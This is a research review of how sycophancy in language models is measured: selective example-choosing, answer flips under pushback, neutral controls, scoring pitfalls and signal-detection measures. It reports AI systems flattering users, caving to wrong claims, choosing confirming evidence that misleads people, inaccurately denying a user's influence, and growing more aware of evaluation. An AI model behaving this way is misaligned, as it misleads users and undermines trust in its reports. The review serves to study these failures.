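Evidence can be slanted even when the sender has no agenda. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, where the AI is the sender and a person is the listener, Batista and Griffiths (2026) argue that a chatbot that picks examples to fit a user's hypothesis will make the user more confident without bringing them any closer to the truth.

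Suppose a user is trying to find a hidden rule about sequences of three numbers and thinks two rules equally probable: "three even numbers" and "even numbers rising by two". With numbers up to 100, 125,000 sequences fit the broad rule but only 48 fit the narrow one. If an example drawn at random from the true rule were 8-10-12, it would be about 2,600 times as probable under the narrow rule, and the user would be right to become almost certain of that rule.

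Now suppose the chatbot draws its examples from whichever rule the user proposes. Users who propose the narrow rule see triples like 8-10-12 and become almost certain of it, whichever rule is true. Users who propose the broad rule see triples like 14-90-6 and become certain of that one. If half the users propose each rule, half will end up convinced of each, and the share who are right will be the same as before the chatbot showed them any examples.

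Batista and Griffiths prove this for any number of hypotheses, as long as users propose each one with a probability equal to their credence in it. Write *p*(*h*) for a user's credence in hypothesis *h* before the example, *h*\* for the hypothesis proposed, and *d* for the example. The average credence in *h* afterwards is

Σ_d [ *p*(*d*|*h*) *p*(*h*) / Σ_h′ *p*(*d*|*h*′) *p*(*h*′) ] × Σ_h\* *p*(*d*|*h*\*) *p*(*h*\*).

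The fraction in square brackets is Bayes' rule, and the sum after it is the probability that the chatbot will show *d*. That sum equals the denominator of the fraction, so the two cancel and leave *p*(*h*). Users' only mistake is to assume that the examples come from the true rule, so the argument doesn't require wishful thinking. Someone who knew how the chatbot chose the examples would give them a likelihood ratio of 1.

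To test the idea, Batista and Griffiths recruited 557 people to play such a game with GPT-5.1. The true rule was that all three numbers must be even. Everyone saw 2-4-6 first, guessed the rule and rated from 0 to 100 how likely their guess was to be right. They then did the same for two more triples, which the AI chose in one of five ways.

| Condition | Instructions for the AI | Found the rule |
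|---|---|---|
| Random sequence | Take triples from a list of random even numbers, whatever the guess | 29.5% |
| Rule disconfirming | Choose triples that fit the true rule but not the guess | 14.1% |
| Agreeable | Praise the person's thinking; nothing about how to choose triples | 11.8% |
| Rule confirming | Choose triples that fit both the true rule and the guess | 8.4% |
| Default | Run the game; nothing about how to choose triples | 5.9% |

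These percentages cover the 504 people who gave a final guess. Average confidence rose by 9.5 points in the confirming condition and 5.4 in the default one, but fell by 20.6 in the disconfirming condition and 56.8 in the random one. The random group found the rule most often but lost the most confidence. A researcher who looked only at the confidence ratings might have concluded that random examples had harmed their judgement.

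The evidence on confidence is stronger than the evidence on discovery. The difference between confirming examples (8.4%) and disconfirming examples (14.1%) could easily be chance (p = 0.143). The gap between the default and random conditions is much too large to be chance, though that comparison was exploratory. Merely contradicting a guess may also help less than showing an unbiased sample. Someone who guesses "rising by two" and then sees 2-8-14 may switch to "rising by a fixed amount", whereas 14-90-6 rules out both.

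Every triple in the confirming condition obeyed the true rule, so the AI misled people without showing them any false examples. A user can mislead a model in the same way by pasting in only passages that support the user's view.

### When influence is manipulation

Whether selecting evidence in this way is manipulation depends on the definition of manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, major revision 2026) groups most definitions by whether they treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure. Two cases show how the definitions differ. In one, a drug company's sales representative shows a doctor three favourable trials and doesn't mention the other seven. In the other, a pharmacist misremembers a trial and sincerely tells a patient that a useless drug works.

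If bypassing reason means influencing people without engaging their reasoning, as subliminal advertising supposedly does, neither case qualifies. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation more broadly, as "hidden influence" that the target is not aware of and could not easily become aware of. The pharmacist's influence is open. The representative's is arguably hidden if the doctor doesn't know about the other seven trials, but not if the doctor knows how the representative chose the three, as Kamenica and Gentzkow's judge would. A weakness of this definition is that it excludes nagging and guilt trips, which people usually notice. Massimo Renzo instead holds that manipulators exploit people's reasoning, intending them to respond badly to the reasons they have. That would cover a representative who wants the doctor to overrate the drug, but not an honest pharmacist.

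*Interpersonal Manipulation* describes trickery as the most influential account of manipulation but rejects it. Robert Noggle's 1996 version defines manipulation as trying to give someone a faulty belief, desire or emotion. Claudia Mills defines it as passing off bad reasons as good ones while knowing that they are bad. If the speaker's beliefs are what matter, the pharmacist isn't manipulating anyone. The representative is if he knows that the other trials undermine his case, but not if he sincerely thinks that all seven were botched. Some philosophers prefer an objective standard, under which the speaker's opinion of the evidence doesn't matter. By that standard, even the sincere representative could count as manipulative. Taken literally, the standard could also cover the pharmacist, who caused a false belief, so an objective account needs a further condition about intent to exclude honest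 mistakes.

Accounts based on pressure place manipulation between rational persuasion and coercion. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a physician who makes clear that they will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient is unconvinced but takes the drug to keep the relationship pleasant. Neither the representative nor the pharmacist applies such pressure, so neither manipulates in this sense. But most philosophers who discuss pressure regard it as only one form of manipulation.

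Joel Rudinow's definition of manipulation covers both deception and playing on a person's weakness. Felicia Ackerman and Shlomo Cohen doubt that any set of necessary and sufficient conditions could define it. On most of these views, whether the representative manipulated the doctor depends on what he knew and intended, and on what the doctor knew about how he had chosen the trials.

A model's answer contains none of this information. Suppose two users, the representative and a student who searched for an hour and found nothing else, paste the same three trials into the same prompt. The model receives identical text and, apart from random variation, will shift its answer by the same amount for both, although only the representative has held anything back. A shift therefore cannot by itself show that manipulation took place. The absence of a shift doesn't rule it out either, since the representative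 may have tried and failed.

In many benchmarks, the sender is a researcher who knows that the added claim is false. On Mills's account, presenting a bad argument for that claim as a good one is attempted manipulation however the model answers, and the answer can show only whether the attempt worked. In an ordinary conversation, an investigator would need evidence about the sender to tell whether they were attempting manipulation, for example what else they had read, or whether they make the same argument when they have nothing to gain.

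## Other reasons an answer changes between the two prompts

Asking whether a shift was warranted makes sense only if the added context caused the shift. An answer can also change because of chance, the choice of questions, the space the model has to reason, the answer format or the scoring.

### Chance and selection

Language models usually pick each word at random from a probability distribution, so two runs of the same prompt can end in different answers. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly, and a researcher asks every question twice with no added context. About 21 of the roughly 70 questions it first gets right will change to wrong, and about 21 of the other 30 will change to right. A researcher who treated these changes as effects of influence would report a caving rate of 30% and a correction rate of 70%, although nobody tried to influence the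 model and its accuracy never changed. If the researcher keeps only the 70 questions with right first answers, accuracy on them will fall from 100% to 70%.

A model that always gets the same 70 questions right and the same 30 wrong has the same accuracy as one with a 70% chance of getting each question right, but it never flips. To tell the two apart, a researcher has to draw several baseline answers to each question. Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026), in *Correction or Manipulation?*, screened 1,860 questions for each of seven models and kept those on which one non-random answer and three random draws all agreed. This screen is fairly weak, because a model with a 70% chance of being right will give three right answers in a row about a third of the time. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, drew 21 answers to each of 240 moral questions. They note that even 21 matching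 answers are compatible with a 13% chance of a different one.

Researchers can remove the randomness by setting a model's temperature to zero, which makes it always choose the most probable next word. But this can hide real influence. Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Are You Sure You're Sure?* that a model that gives in on 20% of draws would appear never to give in at temperature zero. They drew 20 answers per question instead.

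Selection also matters when the first answer is one the model rarely gives. Huang and Zhang replayed conversations with eleven models, sometimes using an answer that the model had given in only a minority of its draws. In nine of the ten models in their main analysis, a user's opposing opinion made the model return to its usual answer 32.5 to 76.8 percentage points more often, and the exact wording hardly mattered. They conclude that such flips mostly show a model returning to its usual answer.

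In *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) measured how closely switching answers is related to prior uncertainty. They drew 50 or 100 baseline answers per question from seven models, then had a user suggest a new, wrong option. On average, models switched 10.6 to 27.5 percentage points more often, depending on the dataset, when their baseline answers had varied than when they had all agreed. On economics questions, Llama 3.3 70B switched 77.2% of the time when its baseline answers had varied and 7.0% of the time when they had all agreed.

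Switching away from a unanimous baseline isn't always sycophancy, because a model can give the same wrong answer a hundred times, and being consistent doesn't entitle it to ignore a user. Guo and colleagues go too far in calling such switches "pure sycophancy". More switching on uncertain questions isn't necessarily a fault either, since weaker evidence is enough to overturn a less confident answer. For a fair comparison between two kinds of pressure, the first answers should be about equally firm. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) does this by sorting questions into five groups according to how far the model's first answer led the suggested one.

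### Neutral controls

Researchers measure the effect of a second turn by itself with a neutral control, which asks the model to answer again or double-check without making any claim. Repeated draws of the first prompt don't measure this effect. In the study by Basta and colleagues, such requests changed 0 to 21% of right answers and 3 to 40% of wrong ones, depending on the model. Llama 3.3 70B changed 4% of its right answers under the neutral control but at least 96% when a user pushed for a different answer, so reconsideration alone explains very little of the change under pressure.

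The size of the remaining effect depends on which control a researcher subtracts. Hu and Qu (2026), in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, tested six open models with up to 9 billion parameters at temperature zero. One sentence asking the model to double-check changed 10.3% of right answers. Six lines of neutral reminders, such as "Please review the question carefully", changed 19.7%. Six lines asserting a wrong answer, with no speaker named, changed 66.5%. The effect of the assertion is therefore about 56 percentage points measured against the first control and 47 against the second. Longer additions can disrupt a model more, and *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) reports that Llama 4 Scout broke down completely after some long conversation histories.

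Huang and Zhang used a stricter control in which they deleted only the user's line from the conversation. Any effect of the closing request to answer again is therefore the same in both versions.

A model can also favor an answer merely because the prompt mentions it. In *Towards a Science of Evals for Sycophancy*, andrejfsantos (2025) gave Mistral 7B science questions after the remark "I think the answer is X", where X was always wrong. Accuracy fell from 75% to 40.7%. When the remark broke off before X, accuracy was 74.2%, so the other words had almost no effect. Accuracy was 56.3% when an irrelevant sentence mentioned a wrong option, such as a shop named "Answer A", and 68.3% when the name matched no option. By subtraction, mentioning the option explains about 12 of the 34 points lost, and the user's opinion about 22. This estimate assumes that the effects add up, and it covers only one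 small model.

### Room to reason

In many two-turn studies, the model has little room to reason before it gives its final answer. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, tested whether this matters with three Qwen3 models (1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters) and OLMo-2 7B. The multiple-choice questions came from MMLU and ARC-Challenge. Each model first chose a letter without writing any reasoning. The user then said, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The model wrote a free reply up to a fixed number of tokens (words or pieces of words) and chose a letter again. Lee read both choices from the probabilities the model gave to the four letters.

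| Model and questions | Reply limit | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 96 tokens | 8.4% | 12.3% | −1.3 points |
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 1,024 tokens | 13.6% | 43.2% | +5.7 points |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 96 tokens | 13.0% | 21.8% | −2.6 points |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 1,024 tokens | 12.6% | 43.1% | +3.8 points |
| Qwen3-4B, ARC | 96 tokens | 3.6% | 21.3% | −0.1 points |
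| Qwen3-4B, ARC | 1,024 tokens | 3.6% | 49.6% | +3.9 points |
| OLMo-2 7B, MMLU | 256 tokens | 16.9% | 27.3% | +1.2 points |
| OLMo-2 7B, MMLU | 1,024 tokens | 19.7% | 33.7% | +2.2 points |

The challenge left the Qwen models more accurate with long replies, but seemed to leave them slightly worse off or no better with short ones. On 1,000 MMLU questions with the longer limit, Qwen3-4B lost about 90 right answers and gained about 147. Caving changed much less than correction did between the two limits, so the short limit mainly hid corrections. All three Qwen gains with long replies were statistically significant, but only Qwen3-8B's loss with short replies was. OLMo-2 7B may have lost accuracy on ARC even with long replies (−1.2 points), though the margin of error includes zero. The net result also depends on how many answers were right to begin with.

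A flip rate can therefore depend heavily on a limit unrelated to the user. At the extreme, OLMo-2 7B never changed its answer when it had to give the second one without any reply.

It is less clear that the challenge itself helped. The model gave its first answer without reasoning and its second after up to 1,024 tokens of reasoning, and Lee had no neutral control with the same token limit. A plain request to reason about the question might have produced the same corrections. Lee suggests that an uninformative challenge acts as feedback if the model can reason before answering, but the experiment can't separate the effect of the challenge from the effect of the added reasoning.

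Lee also looked for signs of caving inside the models by training a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations. Lee scored each method by the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen abandoned answer as more at risk than a randomly chosen kept one, so guessing would score 0.5. For Qwen3-4B with long replies, the model's confidence in its first answer scored 0.797, and adding the probe raised this to 0.841. The probe improved prediction in three of four runs. Confidence doesn't fully explain caving, since Qwen3-4B with long replies abandoned 11.3% of the right answers it had given with at least 90% confidence.

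Lee trained a second probe only on wrong first answers, to distinguish those the model later corrected from those it kept, and then used it to predict which right answers the model would abandon. With short replies, the probe improved on predictions from confidence alone in all three models tested, which suggests that a single tendency to change answers may underlie both abandoning right answers and correcting wrong ones. The probe did not improve predictions when replies were long.

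Lee then tried steering, adding a fixed pattern to the activations while the model runs. In Qwen3-4B this cut caving from 6.1% to zero, but it also cut correction from 13.8% to 1.5%. When Lee steered only where another classifier labeled the first answer as right, accuracy rose by at most 0.4 points, compared with 6.9 points for an ideal classifier that made no errors. In most of the steering runs the model answered without reasoning, so they provide little evidence about whether steering could reduce caving selectively in a model that reasons before answering.

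The models in Lee's study have at most 8 billion parameters, and Lee tried only one uninformative challenge, so the pattern might differ for frontier models or when users give reasons. Results from Gupta and colleagues already differ somewhat from Lee's, in which short replies mostly went with fewer corrections. When the user pushed back and told Llama-3.1-8B to reply with a single letter, the model caved on 80.1% of draws, compared with 59.5% without the instruction.

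### Questions the model cannot solve

A model that can't work out an answer may reject a correct one without deferring to the user. *TrussTutor-Bench* (Apostolakis, Jahedazad and colleagues, 2026) gave thirteen models 200 engineering problems about the forces in trusses. In one condition, a student showed the model a correct solution and insisted that it was wrong. Models still rejected the correct solution in 1.6% to 50.0% of the cases where they had solved the problem on their own.

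This rules out many cases where the model couldn't solve the problem, though a model that solves a problem once may still fail on it later. It also doesn't show whether the models gave in to the student or tend to doubt correct work anyway. Apostolakis and colleagues acknowledge that they can't measure the effect of the student's insistence separately, because no student asked about correct work in neutral terms.

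### Answer format and wording

A model forced to choose between "yes" and "no" may answer "yes" because that is its verdict, because it favours the word itself, or because it favours the option printed first. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separated these by reversing the question, the order of the options and the labels in every combination, over 1.35 million trials with ten frontier models. On a scale where 1 is the strongest possible bias, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had a bias of 0.70 against the word "yes" and 0.21 against the first option, but no clear preference for either verdict. GPT-5.6-Luna, also without reasoning, looked almost unbiased when Huang only reversed the question, but it had a bias of 0.42 toward an affirmative verdict, whatever the words or their order.

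Bias is a serious problem for a comparison with and without added context when the context changes the bias. A constant bias matters less because it affects both answers. Huang and Zhang asked six models arithmetic questions in two opposite phrasings, so a consistent model would say "yes" to exactly one. After a user stated a fairly confident opposing opinion, the combined rate of "yes" across the two phrasings fell by 13.5 points. A researcher who used only one phrasing would have mistaken part of that fall for a change of verdict.

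Swapping the order of the options is a simpler check. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) keeps only questions the model still answers correctly after a swap. Another remedy is to let the model state its decision freely and have a second model classify it. When Huang did this with judges from two model families, they agreed on 99.3% of the decisions both scored.

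The wording of the pushback can change which model looks most easily swayed. In Huang and Zhang's moral questions with free replies, GPT-5-mini's answers moved 38.1 points when the user stated a fairly confident opposing opinion, but only 4.7 when the user mildly disputed the answer without giving an opinion. Claude Haiku 4.5's answers moved less under the opposing opinion (13.1 points) than under the mild dispute (21.7). Across ten models, the ranking under opposing opinions was almost uncorrelated with the ranking under disputes (−0.01 on average). With yes/no answers the correlation rose to 0.65, partly because of the shift toward "no".

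Gupta and colleagues found a similar problem in SycEval, the benchmark of factual rebuttals. SycEval reported that models cave more when an objection comes before their answer than when it comes after, with rates of 61.75% and 56.52% on mathematics problems. But in the two weakest of its four kinds of objection, only the early version named a different answer. When Gupta and colleagues added a named answer to the late version, models gave that answer 14.1 to 49.5 percentage points more often. Once both versions named an answer, the effect of timing reversed in three of five tests, with late objections causing more caving. Gupta and colleagues tested small open models and SycEval tested commercial ones, so the new figures can't be used to correct SycEval's, but the flaw in the comparison is the same for any model.

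Even the position of a formatting instruction can affect whether a model changes its answer. Moving SycEval's request for a concise answer from the objection to the original question reduced the rate at which Llama-3.1-8B abandoned right answers from 54.7% to 42.8%. The same move had no detectable effect on how often Qwen3-4B gave in to objections overall. Researchers can avoid these problems by changing one feature of the prompt at a time, though the best place for an instruction may vary by model.

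### Apologies and scoring errors

A reply can sound like a concession without being one. OLMo-2 7B opened 80% of its long replies in Lee's MMLU test with a phrase such as "You're right" or "I apologize", yet it abandoned only 19.7% of its right answers. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) found that models kept their original claim in 58.7% of replies that contained an apology and 68.1% of those that didn't. Sharma and colleagues counted an apology for a correct answer as a failure, so part of what they measured may have been politeness. Conceding phrases are still some evidence of a changed answer, since Nikeghbal and colleagues found them about six times as often in replies that changed the answer as in those that kept it. But it is safer to ask the model for a final answer after its reply than to infer one from the reply's tone.

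Free-text replies usually need a judge, often another language model, to decide whether the answer changed. If 2% of replies are real concessions and the judge wrongly marks 5% of the others as concessions, the measured rate will be almost 7%. Scoring a neutral control with the same judge removes some of this error, but not the part that occurs when the added pressure produces apologies that the judge mistakes for concessions.

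Researchers usually check judges with kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Basta and colleagues had three people code 100 replies that the judge alone had classified, and 100 of the models' explanations of whether the user had influenced them. The coders agreed with a kappa of 0.907 on whether the model had conceded, but only 0.472 on the explanations. *Sycophancy as Material Failure under Pushback Loading* (2026) reports agreement between judges of 0.88 for debates but 0.36 for questions that contain a false assumption. Researchers therefore need to check a judge separately on each new task, even if it worked well on the last one.

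Software can misread multiple-choice answers too. In Lee's pilot runs, software that searched replies for a letter often picked up an option the model had only mentioned while reasoning.

Evaluations also need a rule for missing answers. Gupta and colleagues counted replies that hit the length limit as not caving. In Qwen3-4B, 21% of replies hit the limit with the formatting instruction in one position and 38% with it in the other, which could have created a false difference. Adjusting for this barely changed their estimate, from −6.1 to −6.3 points. Refusals had a bigger effect in Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie's *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026), which compared nine tests of how well models persuade others. Scoring a refusal as zero persuasion lowered the agreement between the tests' rankings by about a quarter.

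### Evidence inside an "empty" opinion

Even an opinion without reasons is some evidence, and it gives the model a specific alternative to consider. Hu and Qu tested how much weight models give a bare assertion by varying the source label on the same six lines. In two models, the lines changed 97.0% of right answers with no source given and 98.7% when attributed to "an expert", but only 52.0% when the label was an unrelated random string. In the main experiment, asserting an option that didn't exist changed only 15.2%, close to the rate for neutral reminders. Hu and Qu suggest that models treat repeated assertions as evidence and weigh them according to the label. If so, much of what looks like yielding to social pressure may be poor assessment of evidence.

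A study's design can also give the model unintended evidence about the correct answer. Basta and colleagues had users cite a real textbook when they were right and an invented one when they were wrong, so a model that recognised the real titles would have a clue to the answer. This should have made it easier to tell right users from wrong ones, yet four of the seven models were worse at this when users cited a textbook than when they simply disagreed. The clue can't explain that decline, but it may have made it smaller.

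The student in *TrussTutor-Bench* says that friends, a professor and the textbook's answer key all give a different result. If that were true, it would be strong evidence of a mistake, at least until the model had checked each step. The rejection rate therefore measures the model's response to this evidence as well as its reaction to an anxious student.

### When the context reads as an instruction

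The user's message may change the task as well as the evidence. Someone who writes, "I think the Danube is 1,900 km long. How many days would it take to row?" may want a calculation based on that figure. A model that uses 1,900 km has followed the request and may still believe the river is 2,850 km long.

Most of the pushback that Basta and colleagues used ended with an explicit request to change the answer to a particular option, so a model that complied may have just been following an instruction. That can't be the whole explanation for Llama 3.3 70B, which also switched to the user's option at least 96% of the time when the user only repeated "No, the answer is" followed by that option.

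One possible control is to ask the same question in a way that makes clearer whose view the user wants. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) compares a prompt written as if for a casual friend, a neutral prompt, and a prompt that asks for an expert's "honest assessment". If a shift disappears under the last prompt, the model may have been playing along before. The request for honesty could also make it more critical in general, so a researcher should add the same request to the baseline.

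Basta and colleagues asked each model to restate its final answer and then asked whether the user's message had changed it. In 44% of the explanations Llama gave after abandoning a right answer, it misread "message" as the request to restate the answer. Excluding those explanations reduced the rate at which Llama appeared to deny the user's influence from 11.2% to 3.6%.

Models may also recognise the exchange as a test, but the evidence on how much this changes their answers is indirect. Hu and Qu think it is probably not the main cause of the flips they saw, because flips were also common when the wrong answer appeared in a web page or a corrupted log. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) examined the reverse effect and found that training models to be sycophantic tended to make them more aware of being evaluated.

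## Judging shifts by the correct answer

A neutral control can show that added context caused a shift, but a researcher still has to decide whether the shift was good. Most benchmarks use the answer key. A shift to the correct answer counts as good (a correction), and a shift away from it counts as bad (caving). This rule is easy to apply and doesn't require anyone to judge how good the user's evidence was. But the scores depend heavily on which challenges the researcher includes.

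### Tests in which the user is always wrong

Many benchmarks measure only caving. *PARROT*, by Çelebi, Ezerceli and El Hussieni, tested 22 models on 1,302 multiple-choice questions from the exam-style benchmark MMLU. Each model saw every question twice, once on its own and once with a supposed expert confidently endorsing an option, always a wrong one. For a medical question, the expert might be an experienced physician. The main measure is the follow rate, the share of questions on which the model's second answer matched the expert's. It was 4% for GPT-5, 80% for GPT-4 and 94% for Qwen 2.5-1.5B.

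A model that ignored everything users told it would score very well on this test. The follow rate also includes wrong answers that the expert didn't cause. GPT-5 gave the expert's answer on 47 questions, but it had given the same wrong answer without the expert on 35 of them, and it switched from a right answer to the expert's on only seven. Çelebi and colleagues report 82% "robust correctness" for GPT-4o-mini, but this is the share of questions on which it didn't give the expert's answer, and on many of those it gave a different wrong answer. By their own counts, it was right on both versions of only 58% of the questions.

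One-sided tests also make improvements hard to interpret. In *Reasoning or Rambling?*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) had models try to talk one another out of correct answers. When the target model could reason first, the persuader's success rate fell by 3.4 percentage points if the persuader hid its own reasoning and by 10.4 points if it showed that reasoning. Reasoning may have helped the targets spot bad arguments, or it may have made them harder to move by any argument. The study included no correct challenges to wrong answers on these questions, so its figures can't distinguish between these explanations.

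### Counting corrections as well

In *SycEval*, Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro mathematics and medical questions, then challenged both right and wrong answers in four increasingly elaborate ways: a plain contradiction, a claim of expertise, a justification and an invented citation. They call a change from wrong to right "progressive" sycophancy and a change from right to wrong "regressive" sycophancy. Progressive changes made up 43.52% of 15,345 responses and regressive ones 14.66%, for an overall sycophancy rate of 58.19%.

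In three-quarters of the cases counted in that headline rate, models replaced wrong answers with right ones. *FIGS* (2026) objects that the rate uses one label for both giving in to bare pressure and accepting a valid correction. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) reuses the SycEval procedure but scores only regressive changes, arguing that a progressive change is not clearly an error. This removes the mixture but makes the test one-sided again.

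The two SycEval figures are easy to misread even when reported separately, because both are shares of all responses. If half of the first answers had been wrong, these figures would mean that the models corrected 87% of their errors and abandoned 29% of their right answers. If four-fifths had been wrong, the same figures would mean that the models corrected 54% of their errors and abandoned 73% of their right answers.

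Tan, Chin and colleagues (2025), in *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, avoid this problem by giving each rate its own denominator. In their benchmark, DuET-PD, a model first answers a multiple-choice question. A persuader then argues over three turns for a plausible wrong option if the model was right, or for the correct option if it was wrong. After each turn, the researchers ask the original question again but don't keep this check in the conversation. Their caving rate, "NEG-Flip@3", is the percentage of initially right answers that are wrong after three turns of misleading persuasion. Their correction rate, "POS-Flip@3", is the percentage of initially wrong answers that are right after three turns of corrective persuasion.

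| Model | Knowledge: corrected | Knowledge: caved | Safety: corrected | Safety: caved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85% | 51% | 26% | 12% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 96% | 71% | 64% | 24% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 95% | 86% | 61% | 27% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99% | 97% | 72% | 94% |
| Average of nine models | 93% | 79% | 54% | 52% |

The knowledge questions came from MMLU-Pro and the safety questions from SALAD-Bench, where the correct option is the safe one. On knowledge questions, every model switched from wrong answers to correct ones more readily than the reverse, though the difference for Llama-3.1-8B was only two points. On safety questions, five of the seven open models gave up safe answers more readily than they adopted them. A test using only misleading persuasion would have ranked GPT-4o best in both domains without revealing that it rejected nearly three-quarters of the corrections to its unsafe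 answers.

Tan and colleagues emphasise that misleading persuasion reduced GPT-4o's accuracy on knowledge questions to 27%. The model had answered only 56% correctly before the persuasion, so it kept about half of its right answers.

They also compared six kinds of appeal with simply repeating the target answer. In the two GPT-4o models, appeals to evidence raised the correction rate by 7.7 points over repetition and the caving rate by 8.7 points. These appeals made the models easier to move in either direction, without obviously helping them tell good challenges from bad. Sinha (2026) draws the same distinction in *SycoBench-600*, which evaluated seven assistants. Their willingness to update did not by itself imply "correction selectivity", the ability to accept correct suggestions while resisting incorrect ones.

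### When giving way raises accuracy

Whether a model gains or loses accuracy overall depends on how many of its first answers were right. Let *a* be its accuracy before the challenge, *r* its correction rate and *k* its caving rate. A share 1 − *a* of its answers start wrong, and a fraction *r* of those become right. A share *a* start right, and a fraction *k* of those become wrong. So

change in accuracy = (1 − *a*)*r* − *ak*.

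In Lee's test of Qwen3-4B with long replies, *a* was 0.66, *r* was 0.432 and *k* was 0.136. The model gained 0.34 × 0.432 = 0.147 and lost 0.66 × 0.136 = 0.090, a net gain of 5.7 percentage points. Setting the change to zero gives the break-even accuracy,

*a*\* = *r* / (*r* + *k*),

which here is 0.432/0.568, or 76%. If the model had started at 85% accuracy with the same two rates, the challenge would have cost it about 5 points.

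Lee says that the rule predicts the net effect of pushback, but it does so only when someone applies the rates to new questions. When *a*, *r* and *k* come from the same experiment as the net effect, the formula always holds by arithmetic. The rates may also differ on new questions. On the easier ARC questions, Qwen3-4B's caving rate was 3.6% instead of 13.6%, which put its break-even accuracy at 93%.

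The formula also assumes that users challenge right and wrong answers equally often. If they challenge 30% of wrong answers and 15% of right ones, as in an earlier example, the break-even accuracy for Lee's model on MMLU rises from 76% to 86%.

Net change in accuracy is a poor measure of judgement because weak models have more errors to correct. If the DuET-PD persuader challenged every answer to the knowledge questions, GPT-4o's accuracy would rise from 56% to 65%, and Llama-3.1-8B's from 37% to 63%. Llama would gain almost three times as much even though it would accept nearly every challenge. This is because the persuader argues for the correct answer whenever the model is wrong, and Llama was initially wrong on most questions.

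### Separating discrimination from readiness to concede

Signal detection theory can measure how well a model distinguishes users who are right from users who are wrong, separately from how readily it concedes. A simple version assumes that each challenge leaves the model with some level of confidence that the user is right. Across questions, this confidence follows a bell curve, with the same width whether users are right or wrong but a lower centre when they are wrong. The model concedes whenever its confidence exceeds a fixed threshold.

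Discrimination (d′, or "d-prime") is the distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. If it is zero, the model is equally likely to concede to right and wrong users. Readiness to concede (c) is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the centres. The model concedes readily when c is negative and reluctantly when c is positive.

Nobody can observe the curves directly, but two rates are enough to estimate both quantities. Let *H* be the share of challenges the model concedes when the user is right and *F* the share it concedes when the user is wrong. The function *z* converts a proportion into the point on a standard bell curve that has that proportion below it, so *z*(0.5) = 0, *z*(0.8) = 0.84 and *z*(0.2) = −0.84. The standard estimates, which *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) applies to the question of when a model should act, are

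d′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

c = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)].

Here are the results for three invented models, along with the change in accuracy that the break-even formula gives if every answer is challenged.

| Model | Concedes when user is right | Concedes when user is wrong | d′ | c | Change, starting at 66% | Change, starting at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.68 | 0.00 | +14.0 points | −10.0 points |
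| B | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.80 | −1.24 | −20.5 points | −62.5 points |
| C | 0.40 | 0.05 | 1.39 | 0.95 | +10.3 points | −0.5 points |

Model C abandons correct answers least often, and model B corrects the most errors. Ranking by either rate alone would put the wrong model first, because model A is the best at distinguishing warranted shifts from misled ones and model B is the worst.

Still, the best discriminator isn't always the most accurate after a challenge. At a starting accuracy of 90%, model A loses 10 points and C almost nothing, because nine out of ten challengers are wrong and A concedes too easily for such company. With equal costs for both kinds of error, the best threshold is

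c = ln(*a* / (1 − *a*)) / d′,

which for model A at 90% is about 1.3. With its threshold there, A would concede to 32% of right users and 1.6% of wrong ones, and would gain 1.8 points. Its d′ would still be 1.68, although the gap between its two rates would have shrunk from 60 points to about 31. This is why researchers use d′ rather than simply subtracting one rate from the other. It also means that a value of c well above zero can be exactly right for an accurate model.

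### Right and wrong users in one experiment

Basta and colleagues applied this method to seven models: OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Luna Pro, DeepSeek-V3.2, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, and Mistral's Ministral 3 with 3, 8 and 14 billion parameters. The questions covered law, health, business, computer science, graduate-level science and competition mathematics. Screening for consistent answers excluded 14 to 33% of the comparable questions, depending on the model. For each model, the researchers then took up to 150 of the remaining questions that it got right and up to 150 that it got wrong.

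A simulated user then pushed for a fixed wrong answer on the first set and for the correct answer on the second. The user applied one of four kinds of pressure: disagreeing, claiming to be an expert, citing a textbook, or repeating "No, the answer is" followed by the target for up to five turns. The first three kinds grew stronger over three turns, in an order based on ratings by four people. The user never gave a reason and, when citing a textbook, didn't report what it said. A neutral control asked the model to double-check. The experiment included about 23,000 conversations, and a model counted as conceding only if it fully adopted the user's answer.

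The next table compares plain disagreement with citations. "Right" and "wrong" refer to the user, and the percentages are concession rates.

| Model | Disagreement: right / wrong | d′ | c | Citation: right / wrong | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna Pro | 40% / 3% | 1.63 | 1.08 | 70% / 14% | 1.58 | 0.28 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 46% / 4% | 1.64 | 0.92 | 67% / 14% | 1.50 | 0.32 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 79% / 55% | 0.68 | −0.47 | 93% / 97% | −0.45 | −1.66 |
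| Ministral 3 14B | 83% / 53% | 0.89 | −0.51 | 86% / 78% | 0.32 | −0.93 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 84% / 56% | 0.85 | −0.56 | 91% / 81% | 0.44 | −1.08 |
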